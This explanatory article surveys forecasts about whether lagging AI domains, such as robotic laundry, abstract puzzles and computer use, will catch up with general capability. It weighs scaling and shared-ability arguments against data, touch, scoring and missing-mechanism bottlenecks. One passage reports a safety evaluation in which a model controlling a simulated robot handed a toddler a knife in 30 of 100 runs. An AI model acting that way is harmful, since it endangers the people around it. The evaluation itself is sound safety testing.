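# Will lagging AI domains catch up? General-capability and domain-bottleneck forecasts, 2023–2026

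## Uneven AI progress and forecasts about the domains that lag

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced at very different speeds in different kinds of work. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof passed every computer check in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, just after a humanoid robot had run 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot system could reliably take a load of laundry all the way from the basket to the ironing board.

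The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts and published in February, gave a short list of tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. The list included household work with robots and mathematics that requires novel insight. The mathematics entry was out of date within nine months. Forecasters disagree about whether the household entry will also become outdated, and about what would have to happen first.

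### What it means for a domain to lag

A capability domain is a family of tasks that draw on similar skills and inputs, such as mathematics, driving or handling objects. Researchers measure performance in a domain with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and use them to compare models with each other and with people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark scores often overstate what a system will do in practice, partly because the tests leave out the complications of real work and partly because some questions have leaked into the training data.

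The boundaries between domains are partly a choice. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have ten or twenty headings, while one catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000. A good average across a coarse list can hide a serious weakness, and a very fine list will always include some skill that a model performs very badly.

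A lagging domain is one where AI stands much further below skilled humans than it does in its strongest domains at the same date. The comparison has to run through people, because little else puts a contest problem and a folded towel on one scale. Morris and colleagues call the whole idea anthropocentric: a model looks uneven only because its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. Their measure takes the model's score on a task, x, subtracts the human average, μ, and divides by the human standard deviation, σ, which describes how widely people's scores spread:

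z = (x − μ) / σ

They then cap the result, for instance at ±3, so that one vastly superhuman score does not dominate the rest. Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, the model scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which gives z = −1.02. The two results are three standard deviations apart. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores were 2.29 and 0.47, so the gap shrank to 1.8.

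Unlike the puzzle average, the contest average comes from an expert group, so 1.99 must understate the model's lead over the general public in mathematics. A perfect contest paper also earns a z of only 2.5. Once a model is near that score, any further progress in puzzles will look like catching up, however fast its mathematics is improving.

The definition needs a date because models improve while skilled humans stay at roughly the same level. A domain can improve every year and still lag if the strong domains improve faster.

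### How developers train the models

Much of the unevenness comes from how developers build these systems. They begin with pretraining, in which a model processes billions or trillions of existing examples of text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. After each wrong prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. Over weeks or months, on tens of thousands of chips or more, these adjustments add up to a broad base of knowledge. Nobody has to mark the answers, since the text supplies them, but developers still need the examples, and some subjects have far more than others. People have put vast amounts of code and argument online, but they rarely record details such as how tightly they grip a wet towel. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026)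 notes that the internet holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it tasks, score the results, and adjust it to make whatever led to a good score more likely. Sometimes the scores come from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead use results that a computer checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model works through thousands of problems with right or wrong answers, or writes code that passes or fails a test. The method works less well in creative writing, philosophy, and even some sciences, where quality is harder to define. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Metz that coding is not representative of everything AI does because it offers an unusually easy feedback loop.

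### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this unevenness, the "jagged frontier", dates from September 2023, when *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) described the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged line. Two tasks may look equally hard to a person even though AI can do only one of them.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the idea on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. After a baseline task, they randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On a managerial task outside it, they were 19% less likely to get the right answer than colleagues without AI. These were highly trained people doing familiar work, so the result is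 good evidence that users cannot easily tell which tasks lie outside the frontier. It does not show how much work lies outside, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that did.

The experiment measured people using AI, but people soon also used the phrase to describe what models do by themselves. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called this "jagged intelligence". He contrasted it with human intelligence, in which many abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

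Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who took part in the 2023 experiment, later distinguished jaggedness from bottlenecks in *The Shape of AI*, a late-2025 essay in One Useful Thing. Jaggedness is the unevenness of AI's abilities, while a bottleneck is a weak part that holds up an entire job. Even a small weakness can be enough to cause a bottleneck. Mollick's example is a project in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies. It took two days, compared with roughly 12 work-years by the traditional method. But the system could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a human expert still had to step in. Other bottlenecks don't come from limits in AI's abilities. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, clinical trials still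 have to recruit patients and wait for results.

Mollick expects AI to progress in sudden jumps, because laboratories concentrate on whatever is holding a system back, and fixing it makes much other work possible at once. Better image generation, for example, made AI much more useful for slide decks. In the writer Tomas Pueyo's rival view, which the essay also discusses, human ability is mostly fixed and AI's is growing fast, so AI may one day beat every human even at the things it does worst. Its relative weaknesses would then hardly matter. Mollick doubts this, mainly because of AI's limited memory. Language models do not learn permanently from new tasks, and that may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

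In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's newest model and judged it almost as good as human experts at most intellectual work that people do on a computer. Mollick wrote that the remaining gaps were no longer a matter of simple errors. When asked to recreate a famously hard 1941 poetry course as a website, the model produced a first version that was accurate but joyless, and it did not detect the problem. The judgment does not extend to the physical world, which Mollick's definition excludes.

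### The domains in dispute and the two views

Six domains lagged in 2023 and have given forecasters something to disagree about since:

- abstract puzzles, in which the solver infers an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples
- handling objects, from towels to tools
- driving on public roads with no human ready to take over
- visual perception, which includes reading a medical scan or making sense of a cluttered room
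- operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as an office worker does
- learning on the job, so that last month's work makes this month's better

According to the general-factor view, performance in lagging domains improves with general capability, the broad ability reflected in a model's scores across many benchmarks. Each domain has a threshold of general capability at which success starts to rise steeply, and models master the domain soon after they pass it.

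According to the domain-bottleneck view, a lagging domain stays behind until someone supplies an input specific to it, such as recordings of physical work or better robot hands. In one version, the missing-ingredient view, the missing input is a mechanism, such as a way of adapting to novelty, and more data will not make up for its absence.

"Bottleneck" has a slightly different meaning here than in Mollick's essay, where it means the weak part that stops AI from finishing a whole job. In the domain-bottleneck view, it means the missing input that keeps a whole domain from advancing with the others.

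The outcome of the February 2026 list fits either view. Proponents of the general-capability view can argue that mathematics had a lower threshold than housework, and that models have not yet reached the higher one. Those who believe in domain bottlenecks can point out that mathematics had centuries of written work and answers that a computer can check, while housework has neither. Since both explanations are easy to construct afterwards, choosing between them requires predictions that were made beforehand and were specific enough to be proven wrong.

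### What makes a claim a forecast

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects many predictions about household robots, some of them more than 40 years old. One comes from a financial analyst whom *Time* quoted in 1983, and who expected a real market for such machines in about ten years. The forecast has a date, but it is unclear what would have counted as a real market. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that by 2020 "every Korean household will have a robot". This forecast was specific enough to test and proved false, although it left some room to argue over whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts.

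A claim about a lagging domain becomes a forecast when it specifies a level of performance, a date, and the test conditions. If any of these is missing, the claim can fit almost any outcome. For example, someone might have predicted in 2024 that robots would fold towels as well as people by the end of 2026. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The company reports a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput. The prediction therefore came true if "as well" means as reliably as most laundries would want, but not if it means as fast. The robot handled only white towels, so this result doesn't settle predictions about laundry in general.

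Conditions can change the answer even more than the choice of level. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with human labour on cost for just 0.3% of job tasks. Without stated conditions, a forecast that robots would "do most physical work" could be judged right on the first figure and wrong on the second.

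The same model can also do well in one kind of test and badly in another. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. When the models answered in text, their choices were nearly always safe and helpful. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were meant to bring out failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. Because results differed so much between the two tests, a forecast about "AI in the home" has to specify which one it is about.

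Demonstration videos are weak evidence of what a robot can do because they leave out the conditions. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) warns that viewers cannot tell whether a clip shows the one success in 100 attempts, or whether someone arranged the scene to avoid what the robot cannot do. Fung's article in Robohub suggests asking instead whether the robot can handle an unfamiliar object, whether it notices its own mistakes and recovers without help, and how long it can work before someone has to step in.

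Forecasts about mathematics are easier to judge than forecasts about laundry. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that only weeks before the Riemann Hypothesis was proved, betting markets expected a proof in 2035. That forecast was indisputably wrong, because mathematicians had long agreed on the statement to prove, and volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities could check the proof against four published criteria (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Laundry forecasters have to set their own criteria. They might predict that by the end of 2028 a robot on sale to the public will wash, dry and fold a mixed basket of clothes in a home that is new to it, with no remote operator, succeeding nine times in ten and taking at most twice as long as a practised adult.

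## The view that lagging domains follow general capability

People who expect good laundry robots soon, though today's are poor, tend to have one of three reasons. Some think very different tasks draw on the same underlying ability, so a model that improves at mathematics also gets closer to folding towels. Others trust scale, because general methods with enough computing power and varied data have overtaken specialised engineering before. A third group expects AI to become so good at research that it works out how to build capable robots. All three are versions of the general-factor view, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

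### Shared ability

The independent writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2020, explained how training on text might produce an ability that many tasks share. The argument has four steps:

1. What people write depends on logic, on cause and effect, and on much else that they never spell out.
2. A model that predicts text starts with easy patterns, such as which letters are common. Once it has learned those, only harder ones remain.
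3. Eventually it can reduce its errors only by learning the kind of reasoning that produced the text.
4. Given enough variety, the cheapest way to do this is to learn general procedures, which also work on tasks that nobody trained the model to do.

Gwern tracks this progress in bits per character, a measure of error in predicting the next letter or symbol. Random guessing scores 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter occurs lowers that to about 5, and at around 2 a model's sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. Later improvements lower the score only slightly. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits. To gain the last few tenths of a bit, a model has to get things right like whether ice cream melts in a freezer.

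Gwern also applies the argument to driving. Critics often said that self-driving cars would need true reasoning to handle the many rare situations on the road. Gwern replies that, if so, a model that handles them must have learned to reason. Even if this is right, a model that can reason might still be unable to drive.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also argues that one AI skill leads to others. In the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), he says that once AI could generate text, it could also reason and use tools, because these mean generating thoughts and commands. He adds that a model that can debug software, such as Anthropic's Mythos, can also find security flaws, since both tasks involve working on code. But coding and cybersecurity are so closely related that this example is weak evidence about less similar tasks, such as folding towels.

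Huang's statements about robots are more ambitious and less precise. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (May 2025), he said of robotics, "It's a couple years from now, I think it's going to happen." The following January, an Nvidia press release quoted him as saying that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here", although Fortune (2026) found the keynote speech more measured. Neither statement specifies a task that a robot would be able to do. Nvidia has also bet heavily on robotics, so Huang has a reason to sound confident.

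### Breadth through scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods win in the long run if they can use ever more computing power. Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes with neural networks that learn from data.

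Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning.

Sutton's claim is different from the claim that domains share a common ability. The program that beat Kasparov could not play Go or recognise speech. The method carried over, but researchers still had to apply it to each domain separately. A domain could therefore follow Sutton's pattern and still lag for decades, as Go did.

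The scaling hypothesis combines the two ideas. In the strong form Gwern describes, researchers who have found a suitable design can simply train ever larger networks on varied data. Increasingly sophisticated behaviour then emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. In the weaker form, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, scale matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece. This form is close to the missing-ingredient view, since any piece not yet invented could hold a domain back.

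Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, holds something like the strong form. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an internal document from 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed about seven things that matter much more than clever new techniques. These include computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement.

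Amodei's main evidence that broad training leads to generalization comes from OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalize well, but GPT-2 began to do so after training on a broad sample of the internet. A model given a list of house sizes and prices could continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression on figures it had never seen. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as developers extend training from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

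Patel asked whether robotics would quickly follow once AI became what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei answered that models might learn to control robots by generalizing from training on video games, simulated robots or computer screens, or might learn on the spot, as a person does. Either way, "robotics will be revolutionized", though Amodei would "maybe tack on another year or two". Amodei had put roughly even odds on the "geniuses" arriving within one to three years, so on that timeline robotics would follow between early 2028 and early 2031. Amodei did not make clear whether the extra time is for making robots capable or for getting them into use.

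Patel, not fully persuaded, asked why companies build special exercises to train models on individual programs such as Slack if the models generalize so well. Amodei replied that the exercises are meant to provide variety and don't need to cover every skill. Patel also pointed out that Sutton is sceptical of language models. As Patel paraphrased the objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and tailor-made exercises to learn Excel. So people can accept the bitter lesson and still doubt that today's models are the general method that will succeed.

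### AI that solves the lagging domain

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) discusses the objection that slow progress in robotics will limit AI's effects on the physical world. He had once found it persuasive but came to think that robot hardware was "well on its way to being solved" and that what remained was "an ML algorithms problem".

Aschenbrenner concedes that robots have nothing like the internet to learn from, so researchers need other approaches, such as simulation. But he thinks that if people don't find a solution before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, hundreds of millions of AIs working as researchers very likely will afterward. Physical testing and the first production lines will still take time, so he allows for "a few years of delay", but no more.

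This version accepts much of the domain-bottleneck view, including that robots lack an input that somebody has to supply or find a way to do without. The two views disagree about who will do so and how quickly. The forecast could come true even if better language models never directly made robots more dexterous, so evidence against transfer between domains does little to weaken it. Its main weakness is that, as Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out, a better algorithm for robots needs trials in the real world, whereas researchers can test an improved AI researcher entirely on a computer.

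Aschenbrenner also had a stake in rapid progress. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the essay appeared as he launched his AGI investment fund, after OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar connection between AI research and robots in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He suggested that speeding up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI, and he imagined robots that would build more robots. He forecast that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". The forecast has a date but little other content, because factory robots had been doing tasks in the real world for decades.

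### The precedent of language

The best historical support for the general-factor view comes from language. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of internet text. Yet Gwern recounts that, with a few examples in the prompt, it could translate, do arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from a college entrance exam. Researchers had normally built or specially trained a separate system for each of these tasks.

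GPT-3 changed what researchers thought worth building, although it did not beat the best specialised system at every task. Gwern had previously found the argument from text prediction logical but unconvincing, because the approach might have needed more text than exists. In a May 2022 follow-up, Gwern reported that performance was still improving with scale and that large general models had become the minimum for serious work on language.

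Critics had also named specific barriers. Amodei told Patel that people had said models could handle grammar but not meaning, and then that they could not reason. An essay written after GPT-3 appeared, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how wrong that was. But the success did not come from larger-scale text prediction alone, because developers had also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

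This history is good evidence that one general model can make a lot of specialised engineering unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the model can do without relevant data. Translation, anagrams and analogies were all text tasks, and developers had text to train on. Amodei told Patel that some barriers are real and gave the need for data as an example. Patel worried that whenever researchers remove one barrier, they may discover another part of human intelligence that nobody had thought to mention.

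### Why today's performance can mislead

None of these arguments starts from how well robots work now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, defends this choice by comparing two forecasting methods. One extrapolates from what AI can do and how fast it has improved. The other estimates how hard a task should be from the computing power of the human brain, the available training data and the cost of feedback. Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, thinks extrapolation is often better for tasks that AI already does passably, but prefers the second method for tasks that AI does very badly or cannot do at all.

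Extending a lagging domain's past progress can mislead because scores do not rise in a straight line. If a robot succeeds at almost nothing, this method might put success decades or centuries away, even if the robot is one good idea from a sudden improvement. Erdil points to a table of what AI could and could not do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so someone who extended its trends would have missed most of what AI became known for by 2025.

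Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of it would be worth the cost. That leaves 4.6% of all work, with savings of about 15% on each task. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of today's language models, but the estimate leaves out work that AI cannot yet do.

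For such work, Erdil uses the brain as proof of what is possible. For any mental task that people can do, these should be enough:

- about 10^15 calculations per second to run the system
- about 10^24 calculations to train it, which is the brain's rate multiplied by the billion seconds in roughly 30 years of life
- as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit based on the size of the human genome, which takes far fewer than 10^45 calculations to find by an evolutionary search

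For most tasks, developers already have everything on this list except the algorithm. Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find it is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude from 10^30 calculations, which is perhaps what developers have used so far, to 10^45. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be higher because extra computing power can make up for a worse algorithm.

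The percentage depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. Erdil's warning about extrapolation doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is more useful for judging lagging domains. But a believer in domain bottlenecks could accept the warning, since it shows only that poor results today are weak evidence of poor results later, not that general capability will bring the improvement. They could also accept Erdil's own method, which is to consider the data and algorithms for each kind of task. It suggests that AI will master scientific reasoning before perception and movement, for which evolution gave people very efficient algorithms.

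### Giving the threshold a value

Critics can fairly object that no evidence can count against the general-factor view if its threshold has no stated value. Whenever a domain fails to improve, defenders of the view can say that models are not capable enough yet. For example, Amodei told Patel that computer use "has to pass a point of reliability". Scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter, but Amodei did not say what score would be enough.

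Gwern made a more specific forecast in 2020. Judging by eye from GPT-3's results, Gwern expected models to master WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by the time they had ten trillion parameters, about 57 times as many as GPT-3. Gwern could make this forecast because smaller models already had scores to extrapolate from. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted where an ability would emerge before it appeared.

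Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting the delay between two events instead of the date of either. One example, discussed on the AI blog Second Thoughts, is the claim that highly capable robots will arrive at most a few years after AI can do most knowledge work. To make the claim testable, someone has to define "most knowledge work", "highly capable" and "a few years".

One way is to use a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. A forecaster could predict that a robot will pass the earlier laundry test, with a mixed basket of clothes in an unfamiliar home, within three years of the first public model with a one-month time horizon. If a robot passes while models are still far below one month, the threshold was set too high.

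Each version of the view would need one more condition. For shared ability, the robot must need little new training data about laundry. For breadth through scale, it must run on a general system that outperforms systems built for laundry. For the indirect version, AI must have done most of the research that made the robot possible.

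## The view that lagging domains have bottlenecks of their own

People who believe that lagging domains have their own bottlenecks doubt that general progress supplies what those domains lack. They don't expect, for example, a robot to become good at laundry with little data about laundry. Most of them accept that general models are improving fast, and some accept that scaling will eventually be enough. They disagree about what is missing, with candidates including recordings of physical work, a sense of touch, automatic scoring and a mechanism nobody has invented yet.

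### Missing data

The best-known version of the data argument comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the data used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both text and images.

The text part is easy to reconstruct. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, a token being the word or fragment of a word that a model processes. Someone who read day and night would then get through:

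300 × 1.3 × 60 × 8,766 ≈ 205 million tokens a year

Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A person would need about 98,000 years to read 20 trillion tokens. Sawtell-Rickson's total is only 20,000 years because it assumes a much smaller training set, though it also allows the reader time to sleep.

A robot instead needs video matched with the commands that moved its motors. Goldberg estimated that the largest such dataset held about one year of data, which many people and robots had gathered in just under a year. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a similar figure of 10,000 hours for the data that the startup Physical Intelligence collected for its first model. At one year of data per year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up with language models.

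Goldberg considers three ways to go faster and finds a problem with each.

- **Teleoperation.** A person steers the robot through a task again and again while it records every joint position. The data are accurate, but eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in an interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).
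- **Simulation.** This works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works badly for handling objects, which depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
- **Internet video.** YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But nobody can reliably recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers from a flat image.

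The weakest assumption in the calculation is that collection will stay at the 2025 rate. If companies started at 10,000 hours a year and doubled that every year, they would reach 100,000 years of data, or 877 million hours, in about 17 years. If they increased it tenfold every year, they would reach that total in about six years.

Data collection has grown quickly. Scale AI, a data company, gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. In November 2026, Nvidia released 100,000 of its million hours of recordings of people doing tasks, according to O'Shei (2026), *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The recordings include head and hand tracking, which partly answers Goldberg's objection to flat video, but they contain no data on joint forces or touch.

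Robots may also not need as many hours of data as language models. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who estimated that the company's robot data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on text and images together. Starting from 10,000 hours, closing that gap would take 100,000 to a million hours. Nvidia's collection is already that long, but it contains a different kind of data.

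Hours are a poor measure of robot data anyway. In Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), a Chinese panel discussion on robot data, Peng Pai of the robotics company Coowa says that a model may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres on an empty road and more from a single plastic bag at a busy market junction, because a laser sensor and a camera can give conflicting readings of whether the bag is an obstacle. Peng also says that many of the industry's targets, such as a million hours, are conversions from language-model token counts that nobody can yet verify or disprove, an objection that also applies to Goldberg's figure.

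Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs and collecting data while they work. Engineers would use conventional methods, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make the robots reliable enough to sell. Waymo's driverless taxis work this way, and so do the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which had gathered 22 years of data in four years. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he is also arguing for his own company's approach. Parcel sorting also varies so little that the data would be less useful for training a laundry robot than one might expect from the amount.

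Roboticists disagree about how much progress data alone will bring. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a May 2025 debate in Atlanta where Russ Tedrake reported that robots trained on more demonstrations had begun to recover from mistakes without being programmed to. Aude Billard replied that physical tasks vary without limit and real-world data is scarce, so robotics may not progress the way language and vision did.

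### Missing touch and safe hardware

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most of the industry is collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticizes companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people using their hands.

These companies hope to repeat the successes of speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks points out that in each case engineers first put the data into a useful form, although the results seem to show that a network can learn everything from raw data. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split them into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems have a structure, modelled on the visual cortex, that lets them recognise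 a cat equally well in any part of the picture. Language models start from tokens, which depend on the invention of writing.

People have never had a way to record touch, send it somewhere else and play it back, so nobody knows which parts of the signal matter. In each hand, that signal comes from about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

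Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most training produces a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. First, experts had long thought a machine could not master language without experience of the things that words refer to, but language models did, so enough video might make up for the lack of touch. Second, the match film shows what happens when someone who has always relied on touch suddenly loses it, which is not the same as learning without touch from the start. A reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that Stenger's dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that humanoid companies promise robots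 that can do all such jobs. This is a fair reply to the companies, but Brooks acknowledges that handling towels needs little touch, and his reply leaves open how many other useful jobs a robot could do without much of it.

The body also creates a safety problem. Today's walking robots keep their balance by pumping energy into stiff, motor-driven legs. When a robot falls, that energy goes into whatever its legs hit. If engineers double a robot's height and keep its proportions, its mass rises eightfold (2³), as does the energy it needs to move in the same way. A small humanoid that seems harmless is therefore weak evidence that a full-sized one is safe, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from full-sized models. More capable AI might make falls rarer, but it can't change how mass grows with height. Brooks works at Robust.AI, whose wheeled warehouse robots compete with the machines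 he criticises.

### Missing scores

Karpathy's *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, attributes uneven progress to how easily a model can practise a task. For Karpathy, the task must be resettable, so that the model can start again, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skill carries over from elsewhere.

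Towel folding does badly by this standard. The towel has to be crumpled again after every attempt, and each attempt happens in real time, while a language model can work on thousands of mathematics problems at once. Simulation would solve both problems, but simulated cloth and fingers are not accurate enough. Inaccurate simulation is therefore an obstacle in both the data and scoring arguments.

By the spring of 2026 Karpathy had added another condition: laboratories have to care. The example in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), a transcript of a talk, is chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and many people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy's understanding is that OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to the training set. An AI-written summary that Karpathy posted, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), turns the idea into a rough formula:

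capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them prevents a spike. Nobody has measured the terms, so the formula can't yet produce numerical forecasts. It is still a reason to check what went into the training before treating a sudden improvement as evidence for the general-factor view.

Andrew Ng's *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes the work behind such improvements. Once developers had used most of the open web, they had to find, clean or generate data subject by subject. To teach a model to use a web browser, they built many simulated environments where it could practise narrow tasks. Ng writes that people generalise more widely from far less. Amodei had told Patel that such exercises provide variety and need not cover every skill, but Ng's account suggests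 that coverage matters a good deal. If Amodei is right, models should improve almost as much on programs that no exercise covered.

### A missing mechanism

Developers could add data, sensors and scores to the kind of model they already have, but according to the missing-ingredient view, that would not be enough for lagging domains to catch up. The view's three most prominent defenders each think a different ingredient is missing.

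François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, thinks models lack the ability to work out a new method for a task they have never seen. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Simplified, the measure is:

intelligence ≈ (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Chollet's definition measures intelligence relative to experience, so a model that needs a thousand times more practice to reach the same skill counts as less intelligent. On this definition, a developer with enough data can train a model to be skilled in any domain and still be no closer to a system that copes with novelty. Chollet predicted that scaling up language models would not be enough to solve ARC, and that progress would come from combining them with a search for new programs.

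Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, says the missing part is a world model. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed systems that plan by predicting the consequences of actions in abstract terms, without trying to predict every pixel or word. Earlier that year, LeCun had said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. As Aschenbrenner noted, GPT-4 could reason about such things a year later, so that prediction failed, though answering questions about physical objects is much easier than handling them.

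LeCun has also argued that models that write one token at a time must go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets 1% of tokens wrong and cannot recover from an error, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. Models that check their work can recover. For example, the long proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude in November 2026 passed every computer check. The argument is stronger where mistakes are permanent, as when a robot drops a glass.

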